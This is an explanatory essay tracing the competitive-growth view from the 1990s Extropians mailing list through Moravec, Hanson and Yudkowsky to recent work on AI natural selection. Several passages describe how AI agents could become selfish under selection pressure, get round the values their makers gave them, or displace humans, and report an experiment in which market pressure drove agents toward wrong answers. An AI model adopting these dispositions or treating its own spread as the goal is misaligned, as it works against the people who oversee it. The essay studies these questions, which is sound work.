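# Competitive growth as a goal: extropy, evolution and the origins of AI safety thinking

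## What does it mean to treat competitive growth as the goal?

The competitive-growth view is that continuing growth, complexity or evolutionary success, achieved through competition, is itself what makes the long-run future good. The main alternative, value preservation, is the view that human values, or the values people would arrive at on reflection, should steer the future. Futurists and philosophers have argued over the two views since the 1990s, at first on internet mailing lists, and several people who later shaped the study of AI risk took part.

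Suppose machines replace humanity and build a rich civilisation that spreads from star to star. Its members compete hard, and new inventions keep replacing old ones. But none of the machines is conscious, so none of them enjoys anything or suffers. People disagree about whether this civilisation would be a success.

The statistician I. J. Good considered nearly this case in 1970, in a passage that Muehlhauser (2012) collected in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Good thought that a society of unconscious machines could carry on in a complex and interesting way and still be pointless, since "there would be no one there to be interested". He gave this "zombie world" a utility of zero, which was higher than the negative utility he gave human societies in which most people had lived in misery and a few in luxury. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later worked out how competition might produce such a world.

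On a strict competitive-growth view, Good's score is wrong, because rivalry drives the civilisation's growth and nothing else is needed. Someone who holds to value preservation will answer that nearly everything of value is missing. One could reject the case as impossible because anything able to invent so much would also have to feel. That may be true, but anyone who rejects it for that reason is probably counting on the feeling to make the growth worthwhile.

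### Four claims about competition

Most people who praise competition mean something weaker than the strict view. The debate often runs together four claims:

1. Competition will shape the future. This is a forecast, as when someone predicts that firms which let AI make their decisions will drive out the firms that do not.
2. Competition tends to produce good things. This is an instrumental claim: rivalry between drug makers, say, brings cures sooner.
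3. What wins is probably better. This is a claim about evidence: if a new kind of mind displaced ours, its victory would be some reason to think it the better kind.
4. Growth through competition is good in itself. This is an intrinsic claim: a universe that rivalry keeps making more complex is a good universe, whatever anyone in it feels.

Only the fourth is the full competitive-growth view. The terms "instrumental" and "intrinsic" come from ethics. Money has instrumental value, meaning it is valuable because of what it helps bring about. Most people think happiness has intrinsic value, or value for its own sake.

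Some people who make this forecast hate what it predicts. Samuel Butler, whose *Darwin among the Machines* (1863) opens Muehlhauser's timeline, expected machines to end up holding "the real supremacy over the world", and concluded that people should destroy every one of them. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, makes a modern version of the forecast in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He expects companies and armies to adopt whichever AI agents work best. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it will generally do better, and others will copy it. He predicts that the most influential agents will be selfish, meaning that they will behave in ways that spread their own kind at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. Most of his proposals aim to prevent this.

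The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Muehlhauser also quotes, gave a good early example of the instrumental claim. In 1988 he granted that intelligent machines threaten human existence, but he thought we should hurry towards them anyway. Sooner or later, he argued, a deadly virus will evolve or an asteroid will hit, and a bigger and more diverse culture copes better with such disasters. Because larger disasters also come less often, a culture that grows fast enough has, in his words, "a finite chance of surviving forever".

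The arithmetic behind that phrase is sound. If a culture runs a constant 10 per cent risk of extinction each century, its chance of lasting forever is zero. If growth halves that risk every century, the chance is about 81 per cent. But this argument values growth for keeping something alive, and it leaves open what has to survive. Moravec wrote about the survival of a culture, which might outlive everyone able to care about it.

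Statements of the intrinsic claim are harder to find. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) records that Max More, who founded the Extropian movement with Tom Morrow, included "boundless expansion" and "spontaneous order" among its principles. Spontaneous order is order that arises from many independent choices without a central planner. Together, the two principles come close to the competitive-growth view but fall short of it, because a person can want to expand without limit for the sake of what expansion brings. More explained his chosen surname as a reminder to become "smarter, fitter, and healthier", which are good things for a person to be.

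Some views fall in between. Someone might count growth as one good among several, and so rank Good's zombie world above an empty universe but well below a happy one. Someone else might value complexity and care little how it comes about. One way to find out which view a person holds is to ask whether the same growth would be just as good if a single planner delivered it without rivalry. Anyone who says yes values growth for itself and competition only as a means.

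### How natural selection works

All four claims rely on the idea of natural selection, usually extended well beyond biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out the standard account, which the geneticist Richard Lewontin gave in the 1970s. It has three conditions: individuals differ from one another (variation), offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals (inheritance), and some variants leave more offspring than others (differential success). In Darwin's example, wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they raise more cubs. The cubs tend to have long legs too, and over many generations long legs spread through the population. Selection pressure is this tendency for variants that are better at persisting or copying themselves to become more common.

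Philosophers have found gaps in the three conditions. Samir Okasha pointed out that all three can hold on average without the population changing. For example, long legs may not spread among wolves if the long-legged wolves with the most cubs have cubs that don't take after them, while the long-legged wolves whose cubs do take after them have few.

A more important complication here is that selection can keep a population from changing. If each of two variants does better when it is the rarer one, the population settles into a stable mixture. Darwin used his theory to explain why some plants keep two forms of flower generation after generation. So natural selection does not guarantee continuing growth or rising complexity, and anyone who expects competition to produce them needs a further argument.

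None of the three conditions requires genes. Firms differ in how they do things, they keep most of their routines from one year to the next, and some expand while others go bankrupt. Ideas also vary, and teachers pass on the ones that seem to explain most. Hendrycks suggests that modern chemistry descends from alchemy in this sense. His main software example is the web browser. Google's Chrome drew users with tabs, extensions and support for video. Microsoft had given Internet Explorer a protected position, but people abandoned it as more and more websites failed to work in it, and Microsoft's present browser uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. Inheritance here only requires that each version resemble an earlier one, which happens when programmers copy code.

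Software can also evolve in ways that wolves cannot. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models three cases. In Darwinian evolution, an individual's inherited behaviour is fixed, and only selection changes the population. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals learn, and their offspring inherit what they learned. In what the paper calls agent-directed evolution, an individual also generates several variants of itself, keeps the best and decides how widely to search. Some AI systems already work roughly like this. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, agents rewrite their own code and keep the changes that score well.

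Researchers disagree about whether such systems are evolving in any worrying sense. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, compares today's methods to the breeding of domestic animals, since humans set the benchmarks and control which versions get copied. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that breeding can go wrong too, because breeders judge a complex system by its outward behaviour, where rare catastrophic failures may not show up.

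### Is winning evidence of being better?

Of the four claims, the one about evidence is the easiest to test on a small scale. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built two artificial markets, each with twenty competing AI agents. The agents all ran on the same language model and differed only in their system prompts, the instructions a model receives before it starts work. In each of 25 rounds, every agent was given the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units of currency for submitting any answer at all. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with a new one that had a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The markets therefore had variation, inheritance and differential success. The agents never learned the payment rule and had no memory of earlier rounds,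 so they could not plan around it.

In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, and average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent over the 25 rounds. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (roughly, a word or part of a word) they wrote. Accuracy there fell from 37 to 10 per cent, because agents that wrote less also reasoned less and got more sums wrong. In eight of the ten runs of this second market, all the survivors descended from a single founding agent. These lines succeeded by the market's standard despite being very bad at arithmetic.

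Competition can produce better winners when it rewards the right thing, as the accuracy market shows, and it is fair to object that no real customer would keep paying for wrong sums. But real buyers check some qualities and overlook others, and a trait they overlook can collapse because it happens to go along with one they pay for.

Even a contest that rewards nothing except real reproductive success can pick winners that are better in a rather odd sense. In Lo and Zhao's basic model every individual makes one of two choices, *a* or *b*. The environment then takes one of two states, the same for everybody. With probability *p* only those who chose *a* have offspring, and otherwise only those who chose *b* do. Each successful individual has *m* offspring. If a fraction *f* of a lineage chooses *a*, its expected growth, measured in logarithms, is

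log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*),

which is greatest when *f* equals *p*.

If *p* is 0.7 and *m* is 2, any single individual can expect more offspring from choosing *a*. But a lineage whose members all choose *a* dies out the first time the other state comes up. In the long run, a lineage that splits 70 to 30 grows by about 9 per cent a generation, while one that splits 90 to 10 shrinks by about 7 per cent. In the winning lineage, then, three in ten members make the choice that gives them fewer expected offspring, so the lineage's success does not mean that its members are better off.

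A defender of the evidence claim may reply that bad things generally lose in the long run. Nazism, Hendrycks's grimmest example of a successful idea, spread from one man's circle to a whole country and led millions of its own adherents to their deaths, but it lost in the end. Lo and Zhao's findings give this reply some support. They find that when an agent improves itself against a faulty measure, searching harder only takes it to the wrong behaviour sooner, while selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the population, though perhaps slowly. But selection corrects only the failure to grow. If feeling made no difference to how fast machines spread, the machine civilisation would not regain it however long the contest lasted, and its victory would not be evidence of whether the loss mattered.

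### Superintelligence, uploads and singletons

The argument has mostly concerned minds that do not exist yet. A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human in practically every field. Good described an early version of the idea in 1965, calling it an "ultraintelligent machine". He reasoned that such a machine could design still better ones, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. He had already expressed the simplest form of value preservation in 1959, when he wrote that the important thing would be to give these machines "the aim of serving human beings".

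An upload is a copy of a human mind that runs on a computer. Bostrom describes making one by scanning a brain in fine detail, working out its network of neurons from the scan, and simulating that network on a powerful machine. Uploads matter to the dispute because anyone with the hardware could copy one as easily as any other file, which would subject people to the same selection pressures as software.

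A singleton is a world order with one decision-making power at the top level. It might be a world government or a single AI. Whether benign or tyrannical, it could end competition at that level. People who trust competition therefore tend to dread singletons, while those who fear its effects tend to take the idea seriously.

### Where the argument took place

Most of the early exchanges happened online, among people who knew one another. More and Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992; they coined "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. Muehlhauser dates the Extropians mailing list to 1991. Tabarrok (2023), in *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, names Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky among its prominent members. He was surprised by how much of today's discussion of AI and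 existential risk the list had covered by 1996. In 2000 Yudkowsky started another list, SL4, short for "Shock Level 4", the top level on his scale of how startling people find an imagined future. In November 2006 he and Hanson became the main writers on a new blog, Overcoming Bias, where they disagreed at length about how AI would arrive. Yudkowsky's posts there became the founding material of LessWrong, a community site that opened in February 2009.

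## What did the Extropians mean by extropy?

The word "extropy" dates from January 1988, when Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, was playing with physics equations in his journal. He replaced grams with bits (units of information) to look for parallels. Density is grams per cubic metre, so he tried calling bits per cubic metre "resolution". Within a day, as Morrow (1996) recalled in *Original inspiration for 'extropy'?*, he had reached entropy, roughly a measure of disorder. He wanted a word for movement the other way, towards more information. "Negentropy" already had a narrow technical meaning, so he replaced the "en" of "entropy" with "ex", meaning "out of", as Morrow explained in 1997. He did not claim to be the first to do so.

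His friend Max More did the most to define the word. They had met in Los Angeles, where, according to The Observer (1995), More had gone after Oxford to write a doctorate on personal identity. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel gives a short history of what followed in *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000). Their magazine *Extropy* printed 50 copies of its first issue and had several thousand subscribers before it moved online in 1997. Reboil's index of *Extropy* lists Moravec among the contributors, along with Hal Finney and Nick Szabo, who both became important figures in digital currency.

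More also wrote the movement's creed, the Extropian Principles, and kept revising it. It is unclear how many Extropians agreed with him. Hanson (1996) suspected that members of the mailing list mainly shared technical understanding and excitement about thinking carefully about the future. He also admitted he had trouble seeing why spontaneous order was so central.

### From a measure to a metaphor

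Max More changed his definition of extropy considerably across the January 1996 and 1998 versions of *The Extropian Principles* and *Principles of Extropy* (More, 2003).

| | 1996 | 1998 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening words | "a measure of" | "the extent of a system's" | "the extent of a living or organizational system's" |
| Intelligence | yes | yes | yes |
| Vitality | yes | yes | yes |
| Information | yes | yes | no |
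| Order | no | order | functional order |
| Growth | growth | capacity for improvement | capacity and drive for improvement |
| Energy, experience, diversity, opportunity | yes | no | no |

Only intelligence and vitality stayed unchanged. The most important revision for the competitive-growth view replaced "growth" with "capacity for improvement". Something can grow without improving, as a tumour does. "Functional" probably narrows the definition too, since a crystal is very orderly but its order serves no function.

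The pressure to revise came partly from the list. More posted the 1996 version there on 25 July, and a member named Lyle Burkhead (1996) replied the next day: "Measure? in what units?" Burkhead also asked a harder question, which was why we should want more of the eight things even if we could measure them all. He could see the point of increasing intelligence, vitality and opportunity, but he asked why we should want more experience regardless of its kind. He also asked whether More, if he meant economic growth, wanted it no matter what.

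More (1996) conceded much of this. He wrote that some of the items might be exactly measurable, but that extropy as a whole could not be measured scientifically and "measure" was perhaps the wrong word. He dropped "experience" as too vague. He had meant extropic kinds of experience, but he saw that saying so would make the definition partly circular. He meant growth to include personal growth, and proposed adding the word "personal". He was firmer about diversity, which he thought healthy because differing ideas can be used to criticise one another.

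Another member, Tim Freeman (1996), said that More was really "peddling a value system" and shouldn't claim to measure anything without a procedure that produced a number. Anders Sandberg (1996) thought it was too early to try to measure extropy, because researchers still had no good definition even of complexity. When Romana Machado (1996) raised the problem again that December, in *Can we develop a better definition of extropy?*, More answered that he had already taken "measure" out of the definition. He wrote that extropy was a metaphor for "the kinds of things we value" and warned against "pseudo-precision".

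The official wording took longer to settle. In March 1999 More circulated a draft that began by calling extropy a metaphor loosely related to negentropy. Yudkowsky (1999) advised him never to start by defining an idea as something it isn't, and suggested adding that Extropians wanted to overcome human limits "through technology". The Extropy Institute's website included both changes by the time Goertzel quoted it in 2000. By 2003 More was telling readers to take extropy "only as a metaphor representing all that contributes to our flourishing".

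That answers Burkhead's question about units, but a metaphor gives no way to work out whether a culture's extropy has gone up or down when a change makes it cleverer but less varied. So people can't use "increase extropy" to decide what to do when the good things on the list conflict.

Taken alone, the 2003 definition also has the odd implication that I. J. Good's civilisation of unconscious machines might have a great deal of extropy, since it would be intelligent, well organised and driven to improve. It would have little if extropy stands for *our* flourishing. More had already remarked in a footnote to *Order Without Orderers* (1991) that intelligence and consciousness may not always go together, and that people who wanted to upload themselves would want to be sure of having both.

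### Expansion, self-transformation and evolution

In 1996 there were five principles: Boundless Expansion, Self-Transformation, Dynamic Optimism, Intelligent Technology and Spontaneous Order. Their initials spell "best do it so".

The principle of Boundless Expansion sounds the most like growth as an end in itself. Under it, More called for seeking more intelligence, wisdom and effectiveness, an unlimited lifespan, and the removal of limits to "self-actualization", ending with "Expanding into the universe and advancing without end." In 1998 he renamed the principle Perpetual Progress. He explained in 2000 that the old name had sounded to many people like "growth for growth's sake", a plan to "pave over the universe", and that he wanted to stress improvement. In the 2003 summary he replaced the line about the universe with "Growing in healthy directions without bound", which requires growth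 to meet some standard of health.

Self-Transformation meant that people should keep improving themselves morally, intellectually and physically. The methods included meditation, smart drugs and, eventually, uploading. More paired this ambition with "affirming our current worth", and in 1998 he added that Extropians should concentrate on changing themselves rather than other people.

More used "evolution" loosely, though some of his passages sound like the competitive-growth view. In 1996 he wrote, "We seek to sustain and quicken this evolutionary process of expanding extropy," and elsewhere in the same document, "Let us advance the wave of evolutionary progress." His history of evolution runs from chemical reactions through instinct to conscious learning, and then to science, which sped it up. The next step was for people to redesign themselves on purpose. This is closer to what Lo and Zhao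 call agent-directed evolution than to Darwin's natural selection, and it doesn't require anyone to starve.

More also put firm limits on what anyone could do to speed things up. He called coercion unacceptable, including coercion for the "good of the whole". In 1998 he wrote, "We do not pursue technological advance for its own sake", and described law and government as means to "happiness and progress". In 2003 he said that each person should be free to decide how to change and how to stay the same. He would have left alone a person who refused every enhancement, even though that person would be an obstacle if quickening evolution were the supreme goal.

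### Spontaneous order

The idea behind the fifth principle came from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices let a market coordinate people who know almost nothing about one another. If frost kills much of a coffee crop, the price rises, so drinkers on other continents buy less and growers elsewhere plant more, though few of them have heard about the frost. Barry (1982) writes in *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order* that the result looks like the work of "an omniscient mind". In 1991, More argued that no central planner could do the same job, however powerful the planner's computers, because much of the necessary knowledge is tacit. For example, a shopkeeper may have a knack for dealing with customers that she can't put into words, but her prices still reflect it.

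Max More put biological evolution in the same category, along with language, crystals, the brain and the Game of Life, a computer model in which simple rules for switching cells on and off produce patterns. In all of these, parts follow rules and form an order that no one designed. He didn't think such orders were always better. Writing a paper, for example, requires deliberately organising one's thoughts.

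His markets, though, had rules that evolution in the wild lacks. People own themselves and their property, and nobody may use force or fraud. The losers also fare differently because, as More noted, people usually survive when their ideas lose out.

The breadth of the term caused disagreement on the list. Freeman took the claim to be that if things repeatedly reorganise and compete, the resulting order is likely to be "good" in some sense. Goertzel (1996) objected that this amounts to calling a social system's "large-basined attractors" (the states it settles into from many different starting points) good. Some of those states may be persistent and bad, as delusions are in individuals. Anyone who calls them good needs a separate definition of "good" and a reason to expect the states to meet it.

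More replied that free markets may not produce the best result, but they produce better ones than any other known system. He also saw no way to judge a result except through "the free choices of individuals contracting with one another". A free market can hardly fail that standard. The standard also doesn't apply where nobody makes contracts, so we can't use it to judge whether it was good that the dinosaurs died out.

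Governments were an awkward case, because they also grew up without anyone designing the whole. More said that they resulted from a kind of spontaneous order but were not examples of it. Another member, Sarah Marr, asked whether he was reserving the term for orders that Extropians liked. More said no, and agreed that some spontaneous orders are not good by extropic standards. Peter McCluskey (1996) then gave the evolutionary reading in its simplest form. He wrote that entities that expand or reproduce tend to dominate a system, and that he saw no reason to expect clear or simple rules beyond that. On this reading, a government agency can be as spontaneous as a market. On 19 August, More announced that he was removing the principle, partly because it might imply that Extropians like *all* spontaneous orders and whatever they produce.

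In September a newcomer, Jeff Dee (1996), asked about the ambiguity. He associated the phrase with complexity theory and evolution, but Extropians mostly seemed to use it for a certain kind of society. He thought the wider sense mattered more. Sandberg answered that society was just the application that interested most members. More agreed, listing economics, evolution, the brain and "agoric" computing, in which programs bid against one another for memory.

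Officially, then, the principle meant both, but as a guide to how people should live it was mostly about society. More planned to replace it with a principle of Self-Ownership, which listed spontaneous order alongside free markets under "Voluntary Relationships". By 1998 he had settled on Open Society and Self-Direction instead. Natural selection isn't constrained by self-ownership, so by then the principle was no longer an endorsement of evolution in general.

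### Which claims about competition did they make?

Max More repeatedly made the instrumental claim. He ended his 1991 essay by calling spontaneous order integral to achieving Boundless Expansion, and in 1996 he praised markets because they "spur the technological and social progress" that Extropians wanted. He also made forecasts, such as that society was evolving away from feudalism, and even from democracy, towards power shared among independent agents. Freeman's message is a fairly pure case of the claim that what wins is probably better, which More accepted only for free markets.

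The Extropian principles don't claim that competitive growth is good in itself. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier saw it differently, describing Extropians as believing that nothing we can think of matters as much as the wonders evolution's "big process" will yield. A reader who had seen only the lines about quickening evolution might well agree with him. But Max More denied deriving the principles from any ultimate value, and said they arose from "a network of interconnected ideas". That leaves room to value intelligence or growth for its own sake, as one good among several, without making rivalry the goal.

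If asked whether growth directed by a single planner would be just as good, More would have said that no planner could deliver it. Even if one could, he had grounds to object, because planners give orders. But that objection is about losing liberty, and people can have a lot of liberty without much rivalry.

### Moravec's machine descendants

Hans Moravec came closer to the full competitive-growth view. His *Mind Children* (1988) was among the first books on More's 1996 reading list, and More had reviewed it in the second issue of *Extropy*. Moravec expected robots to equal humans within decades and then keep improving themselves. He wrote that a "postbiological" world of such machines would differ from ours as much as the living world differs from the lifeless chemistry before it. He was cheerful about this prospect, and in a passage quoted in Rasmus's review of the book, he wrote that what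 awaits us is "not oblivion" but a future best described as "postbiological or even supernatural". In *No Loyalty to DNA*, published in the *New Yorker*, Leithauser took him to be asking readers to redraw the tree of life, with organic and inorganic life as its two main branches.

Besides the argument about surviving disasters, Moravec had an argument about inheritance. Our genes usually outlive us in our children and relatives, but "too many hard-earned aspects of our mental existence simply die with us." Machines could carry those on, so he could regard them as a kind of offspring. This is close to value preservation, because it matters that something of *ours* continues. But Moravec also held that a mind hoping for immortality must be ready to "adapt constantly from the inside", and a mind that adapts enough may keep little of what it set out to save.

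By 1993 Moravec seemed not to mind. According to Goertzel, when the writer Mark Dery asked him about the social effects of robots, Moravec answered that people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". He said that unhappy lives and horrible deaths had always been part of life's history, and that "what really matters in the long run is what's left over". This makes survival the test of what matters, but it does not say that the contest is good in itself. When Dery objected to his comparison between extinct reptiles and people at the bottom of society, Moravec stood by it.

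### Goertzel's charge and the Extropian answer

For Goertzel, that exchange showed what was wrong with the movement. He called its vision "Social-Darwinist", after the doctrine that success in society is survival of the fittest and the misery of the losers is natural. He also recalled that a friend, the Extropian programmer Sasha Chislenko, had once told him, "tongue only halfway in cheek", that sellers should meter air and let those who couldn't pay suffocate. Extropians claimed that free markets would help the poor but wrote very little about how. When Goertzel suggested on the list that compassion might be an ethical universal, some members flamed him and a few posted refutations in the style of Ayn Rand. He imagined future cyborg despots citing Extropian writings to argue that killing off humans hardly mattered, since humans were becoming obsolete anyway.

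Some of Goertzel's criticism is poorly supported. He himself says that Moravec was playing devil's advocate and that Chislenko was unfailingly kind, and he quotes More's view that the ideal Extropian would "exude benevolence". He has a good case about the movement's tone and what it neglected, but a much weaker one about its stated principles.

An Extropian could answer him from those principles. More wrote in 2003 that self-direction belongs to everyone and so demands "trade not domination". By that standard, the despots would be breaking the most basic rule. On the poor, a list member named Lee argued in September 2000 that a hungry man needs food and shelter more than empathy, and asked which economic system produces the most of both. Damien Broderick (2000) retorted that Lee might compare the number of visibly homeless people in the United States with the number in Australia, "that nest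 of socialist vipers".

More also argued that powerful beings would have reason to behave decently. His argument relies on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither cheats than if both do. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments in which players repeated the game. In each round, they scored 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both cheated. If only one cheated, the cheat scored 5 and the other scored 0. The strategy that did best was Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. With these scores, nobody can gain by cheating a Tit-for-Tat player if the chance of another round is always at least two in three. More reasoned that cooperation should spread because people who live for centuries will keep meeting one another and computer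 networks will keep a record of who cheats.

The argument works for agents who can hurt or help each other, as More acknowledged when he wrote of agents "capable of impacting one another". A human among far more capable machines might have nothing they want and no way to retaliate. That person could run out of money for air without anyone using force or breaking a contract. Their only protection would be the machines' benevolence, which More said was a disposition to help others and not an obligation to sacrifice one's own interests.

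## Would natural selection still govern superintelligent machines?

If people come to depend on the benevolence of far more capable machines, they will need that benevolence to last. Suppose some machines spend part of their resources looking after humans while others put everything into growth. If natural selection still acts on them, the caring machines may dwindle to a tiny minority, whatever their designers intended. If it doesn't, the machines could keep their original values.

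The Extropians and their successors argued for years about whether natural selection would still govern superintelligent machines. Their disagreement was about what would happen, and some of those who most firmly expected selection to continue thought its results would be bad for humans.

### Superintelligences that stay at home

In September 1996, members of the Extropians list discussed the Fermi paradox, the question of why we see no sign of intelligent life if it tends to spread, in a thread titled "Darwinian Extropy". Dan Clemmensen suggested that a superintelligence might take over its star system, use all the matter there for computing, and never leave. A ship sent to another star uses up mass that could be computing at home immediately, and the wait for any return would feel enormous to a very fast mind. To a mind running a million times faster than a human one, a ten-year journey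 would feel like ten million years.

Hanson (1996) thought selection would undo this. He wrote that a superintelligence the size of a star system would have many components, and that even if most of them lost interest in further growth, some would not. Some would want to explore for its own sake.

Hanson also argued that discount rates are "evolutionarily endogenous", meaning that competition shapes them. A discount rate measures impatience by how much less a benefit counts for each year of waiting. At 5 per cent a year, a benefit a thousand years away counts for less than a billionth of a trillionth of the same benefit today, while at 0.1 per cent it still counts for more than a third. Components that favour quick returns do well while a system is growing fast. Once they have used up the local matter and growth stops, components that give weight to longer and longer spans come to dominate,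 until a slow voyage to another star looks like a good investment.

Clemmensen answered that this assumed more than one superintelligence per system. He suggested that each system might have only one, and that all of them might have reached the "same super-logical conclusion" that star travel isn't worthwhile. Hanson replied the next day that whether something is worthwhile depends on what one wants, so Clemmensen needed some process that would make minds everywhere care almost nothing about the distant future. Selection can make preferences converge, but here it would push them toward caring more about the distant future.

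Anders Sandberg (1996) gave a physical reason to doubt that one mind could stay unified. Light takes about 43 minutes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, so a mind spread over a star system would be very slow unless its parts could act on their own. He pictured a slow "metamind" setting overall goals for smaller, quicker minds, and saw no reason some of these wouldn't leave to found systems of their own.

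Clemmensen reasonably replied that a superintelligence could consciously control its own architecture, so it needn't tolerate parts that didn't conform. Hanson said this was possible but that Clemmensen hadn't made it plausible. He thought that without a known process that enforces conformity, we should expect diversity, at least across the whole visible universe.

That last qualification matters because, if there are a great many independent civilisations, a few that like to travel are enough to fill the sky. Hanson noted later that month that even if the inhabitants of only one star system in ten wanted to see the distant universe up close, almost all of the puzzle would remain, since explaining the silence required odds of something like one in 10²⁰. For a single system under a single mind, though, he had only a presumption in favour of diversity, and Clemmensen had given a reason why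 it might fail.

### Patient descendants

The following April, in *Evolved Preferences*, Hanson (1997) tried to work out what selection would favour. If people like us dominated a rich future civilisation, he wrote, "what a glorious place it might be", since they would value what we value. But he wasn't sure our descendants would want what we want, and he used two economics papers as a guide.

In the first, Lawrence Blume and David Easley examine which investors end up with most of the wealth when each one's fortune simply grows or shrinks, as in asexual reproduction. The winners have three traits. They hardly discount the future. Their beliefs are as close to the truth as any in the population, and they update them by the rules of probability. They also value wealth logarithmically, so doubling one million matters as much to them as doubling one thousand. Such an investor never stakes everything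 on a single bet, however good the odds. Lo and Zhao's lineages, which split their choices between two possible environments, succeed for the same mathematical reason.

The other paper, by Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart, deals with sexual reproduction. A child carries half of each parent's genes, so in a stable population selection should lead people to discount the future by a factor of two per generation. With 25-year generations, that comes to about 2.8 per cent a year, and Hanson noted that the theory fits historical interest rates. The rate also varies with age and sex. In the tribal conditions the paper models, young men discount the future heavily, while children and men over 35 are more patient.

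Hanson combined the two results to predict a future of "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians", unlike the impatient, optimistic young men of science fiction. He reasoned that sex is partly a way of exchanging information, and that as people find better ways to exchange it, asexual reproduction should win out because of its longer time horizon.

Hanson had said that values depend less on sex to spread than factual beliefs do, because there are far fewer possible basic values. Another member, Eric Watt Forste, replied that there may be just as few general principles for deciding what to believe. Hanson accepted the correction and restated his claim to cover anything with a small range of options, such as a discount rate. In the same message, he said that human values were probably "way out of equilibrium", which was why he wanted to know where the equilibrium lay.

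Hanson's idea of a glorious future was one full of people like us, but his analysis predicted that selection would move away from it. The prediction covers only patience, caution and accuracy, and leaves open what the patient descendants are saving for. Someone who wanted to fill the galaxy with happy children could be as patient as someone who wanted to fill it with copies of himself. Selection would favor the second only once the first began to spend on something that didn't help her grow.

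### Does a self-improving AI evolve?

In September 1998 Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether evolution would apply to AI. Yudkowsky was planning what he called a seed AI, a program that would improve itself by rewriting its own code. Hanson said "evolution there will be", because AIs would have "genes", in the sense of things that code for their structure, and some structures would reproduce more than others. He said the process might be Lamarckian, with AIs passing on what they had learned.

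Yudkowsky (1998) thought the comparison with human history was misleading, because humans were improved by a separate process, evolution, whereas a seed AI would improve itself.

Two days later Yudkowsky expressed the difference as an equation, *y*′ = *P*(*y*). The AI's rate of progress would depend on its current intelligence, whereas humans hadn't become better at evolving as evolution made them cleverer. He didn't think a real AI would follow so simple an equation. He also wrote that if Lamarckian evolution can happen to a single entity, the term covers "every form of improvement in existence". An AI that neither reproduces nor mutates randomly isn't evolving in the biologist's sense. He was happy to use small evolving processes inside the AI, for instance to recognise patterns. But he doubted anyone would have enough computing power to evolve a thousand competing seed AIs before someone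 had enough to build one that improved itself.

Yudkowsky was right that one program editing itself is not natural selection, because one program is not a population. But Hanson had a reason to expect many programs. He thought the whole world economy improves together through a huge number of small steps, and that big, easy improvements are so rare that no isolated project is likely to find a long run of them. If so, there will be many AIs at a similar level, and each can improve itself while the successful ones multiply. Yudkowsky expected long bottlenecks followed by sudden breakthroughs, one of which might carry a single AI far beyond everyone else. Much of their disagreement about evolution was therefore about how fast one AI could pull ahead. Events so far fit Hanson's view better on this point, since many companies now develop AI systems side by side and borrow from one another.

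### Leitl against the Sysop

By 2000 Yudkowsky was proposing that one AI *should* pull ahead. He called it the Sysop, after the system operator who looks after a computer network. It would keep order for everyone, with instructions to be friendly while preserving individual rights. He offered it partly as an answer to "grey goo", runaway machines that turn everything within reach into copies of themselves. Today the Sysop would be called a singleton.

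Leitl (2000) replied with a long list of challenges. Several concerned prediction, such as how anyone could be sure that the AI would stay within its constraints while it grew vastly more complex. In his Darwinian challenges, he asked how programmers could build such an AI without using evolution, and what would stop self-copying programs from arising "in its very fabric" or invading from outside. He also asked what would happen when distant parts of the Sysop disagreed.

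The first of these depended on Leitl's view of how people would create AI. He had written earlier that month that explicit programming would never produce superintelligence, and that the only visible routes were to copy the development of the brain or to breed programs. Yudkowsky answered the list the same day, calling evolution "the degenerate case of intelligent design in which intelligence equals zero". He asked why anyone who already had a seed AI would have it test millions of stupid mutations when it could test millions of clever ones.

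That is a good answer about where new designs would come from, but it doesn't settle which designs would spread. Yudkowsky also said he no more expected distant parts to develop conflicting motives than to come up with different laws of arithmetic. The analogy is doubtful. Two calculators agree on a sum because only one answer is correct, and checking can reveal a faulty calculator. Distant machines will share goals only if someone gave them the same goals and those goals haven't changed. He said defending the solar system against the invading replicators would be the Sysop's problem, and that every other possible future had the same problem.

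Leitl's deeper objection was that the Sysop would be metastable, like a ball resting in a hollow halfway down a hill. It would hold power because it got there first, and would keep everyone else from rising until something dislodged it. Leitl called it a "pet god", and warned that if it kept rewriting pieces of itself, "Darwin really really wants to come in through every back door". In a passage that Molloy (2000) quoted in October, he also argued that the Sysop must either keep everybody within its own limited reach or send a clone of itself elsewhere, which would create a population of superintelligences. He noted that one way out would be to make the clones brittle, so that they could never turn malign.

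Leitl believed that nobody could escape evolution for good, but he didn't welcome this. He thought Yudkowsky was right to suspect that an evolved AI was extremely unlikely to be friendly to humans.

### The SL4 exchange of 2004

On the last day of 2003 Wei Dai, a computer engineer and a regular on these lists, posted a message that he later republished as *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment*. He asked why humans aren't "faithful servants" of their genes. Genes built human brains, yet people use birth control, and some societies have fallen below replacement fertility. Dai feared that a superintelligence would get round the desires its makers had given it just as easily. He suggested, among other things, making it a singleton, so that no other minds could expose it to persuasive ideas. His example suggests that intelligent creatures can escape the results selection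 would favour, at least for a while. They may not escape them forever, because people who want large families for heritable reasons will tend to become more common.

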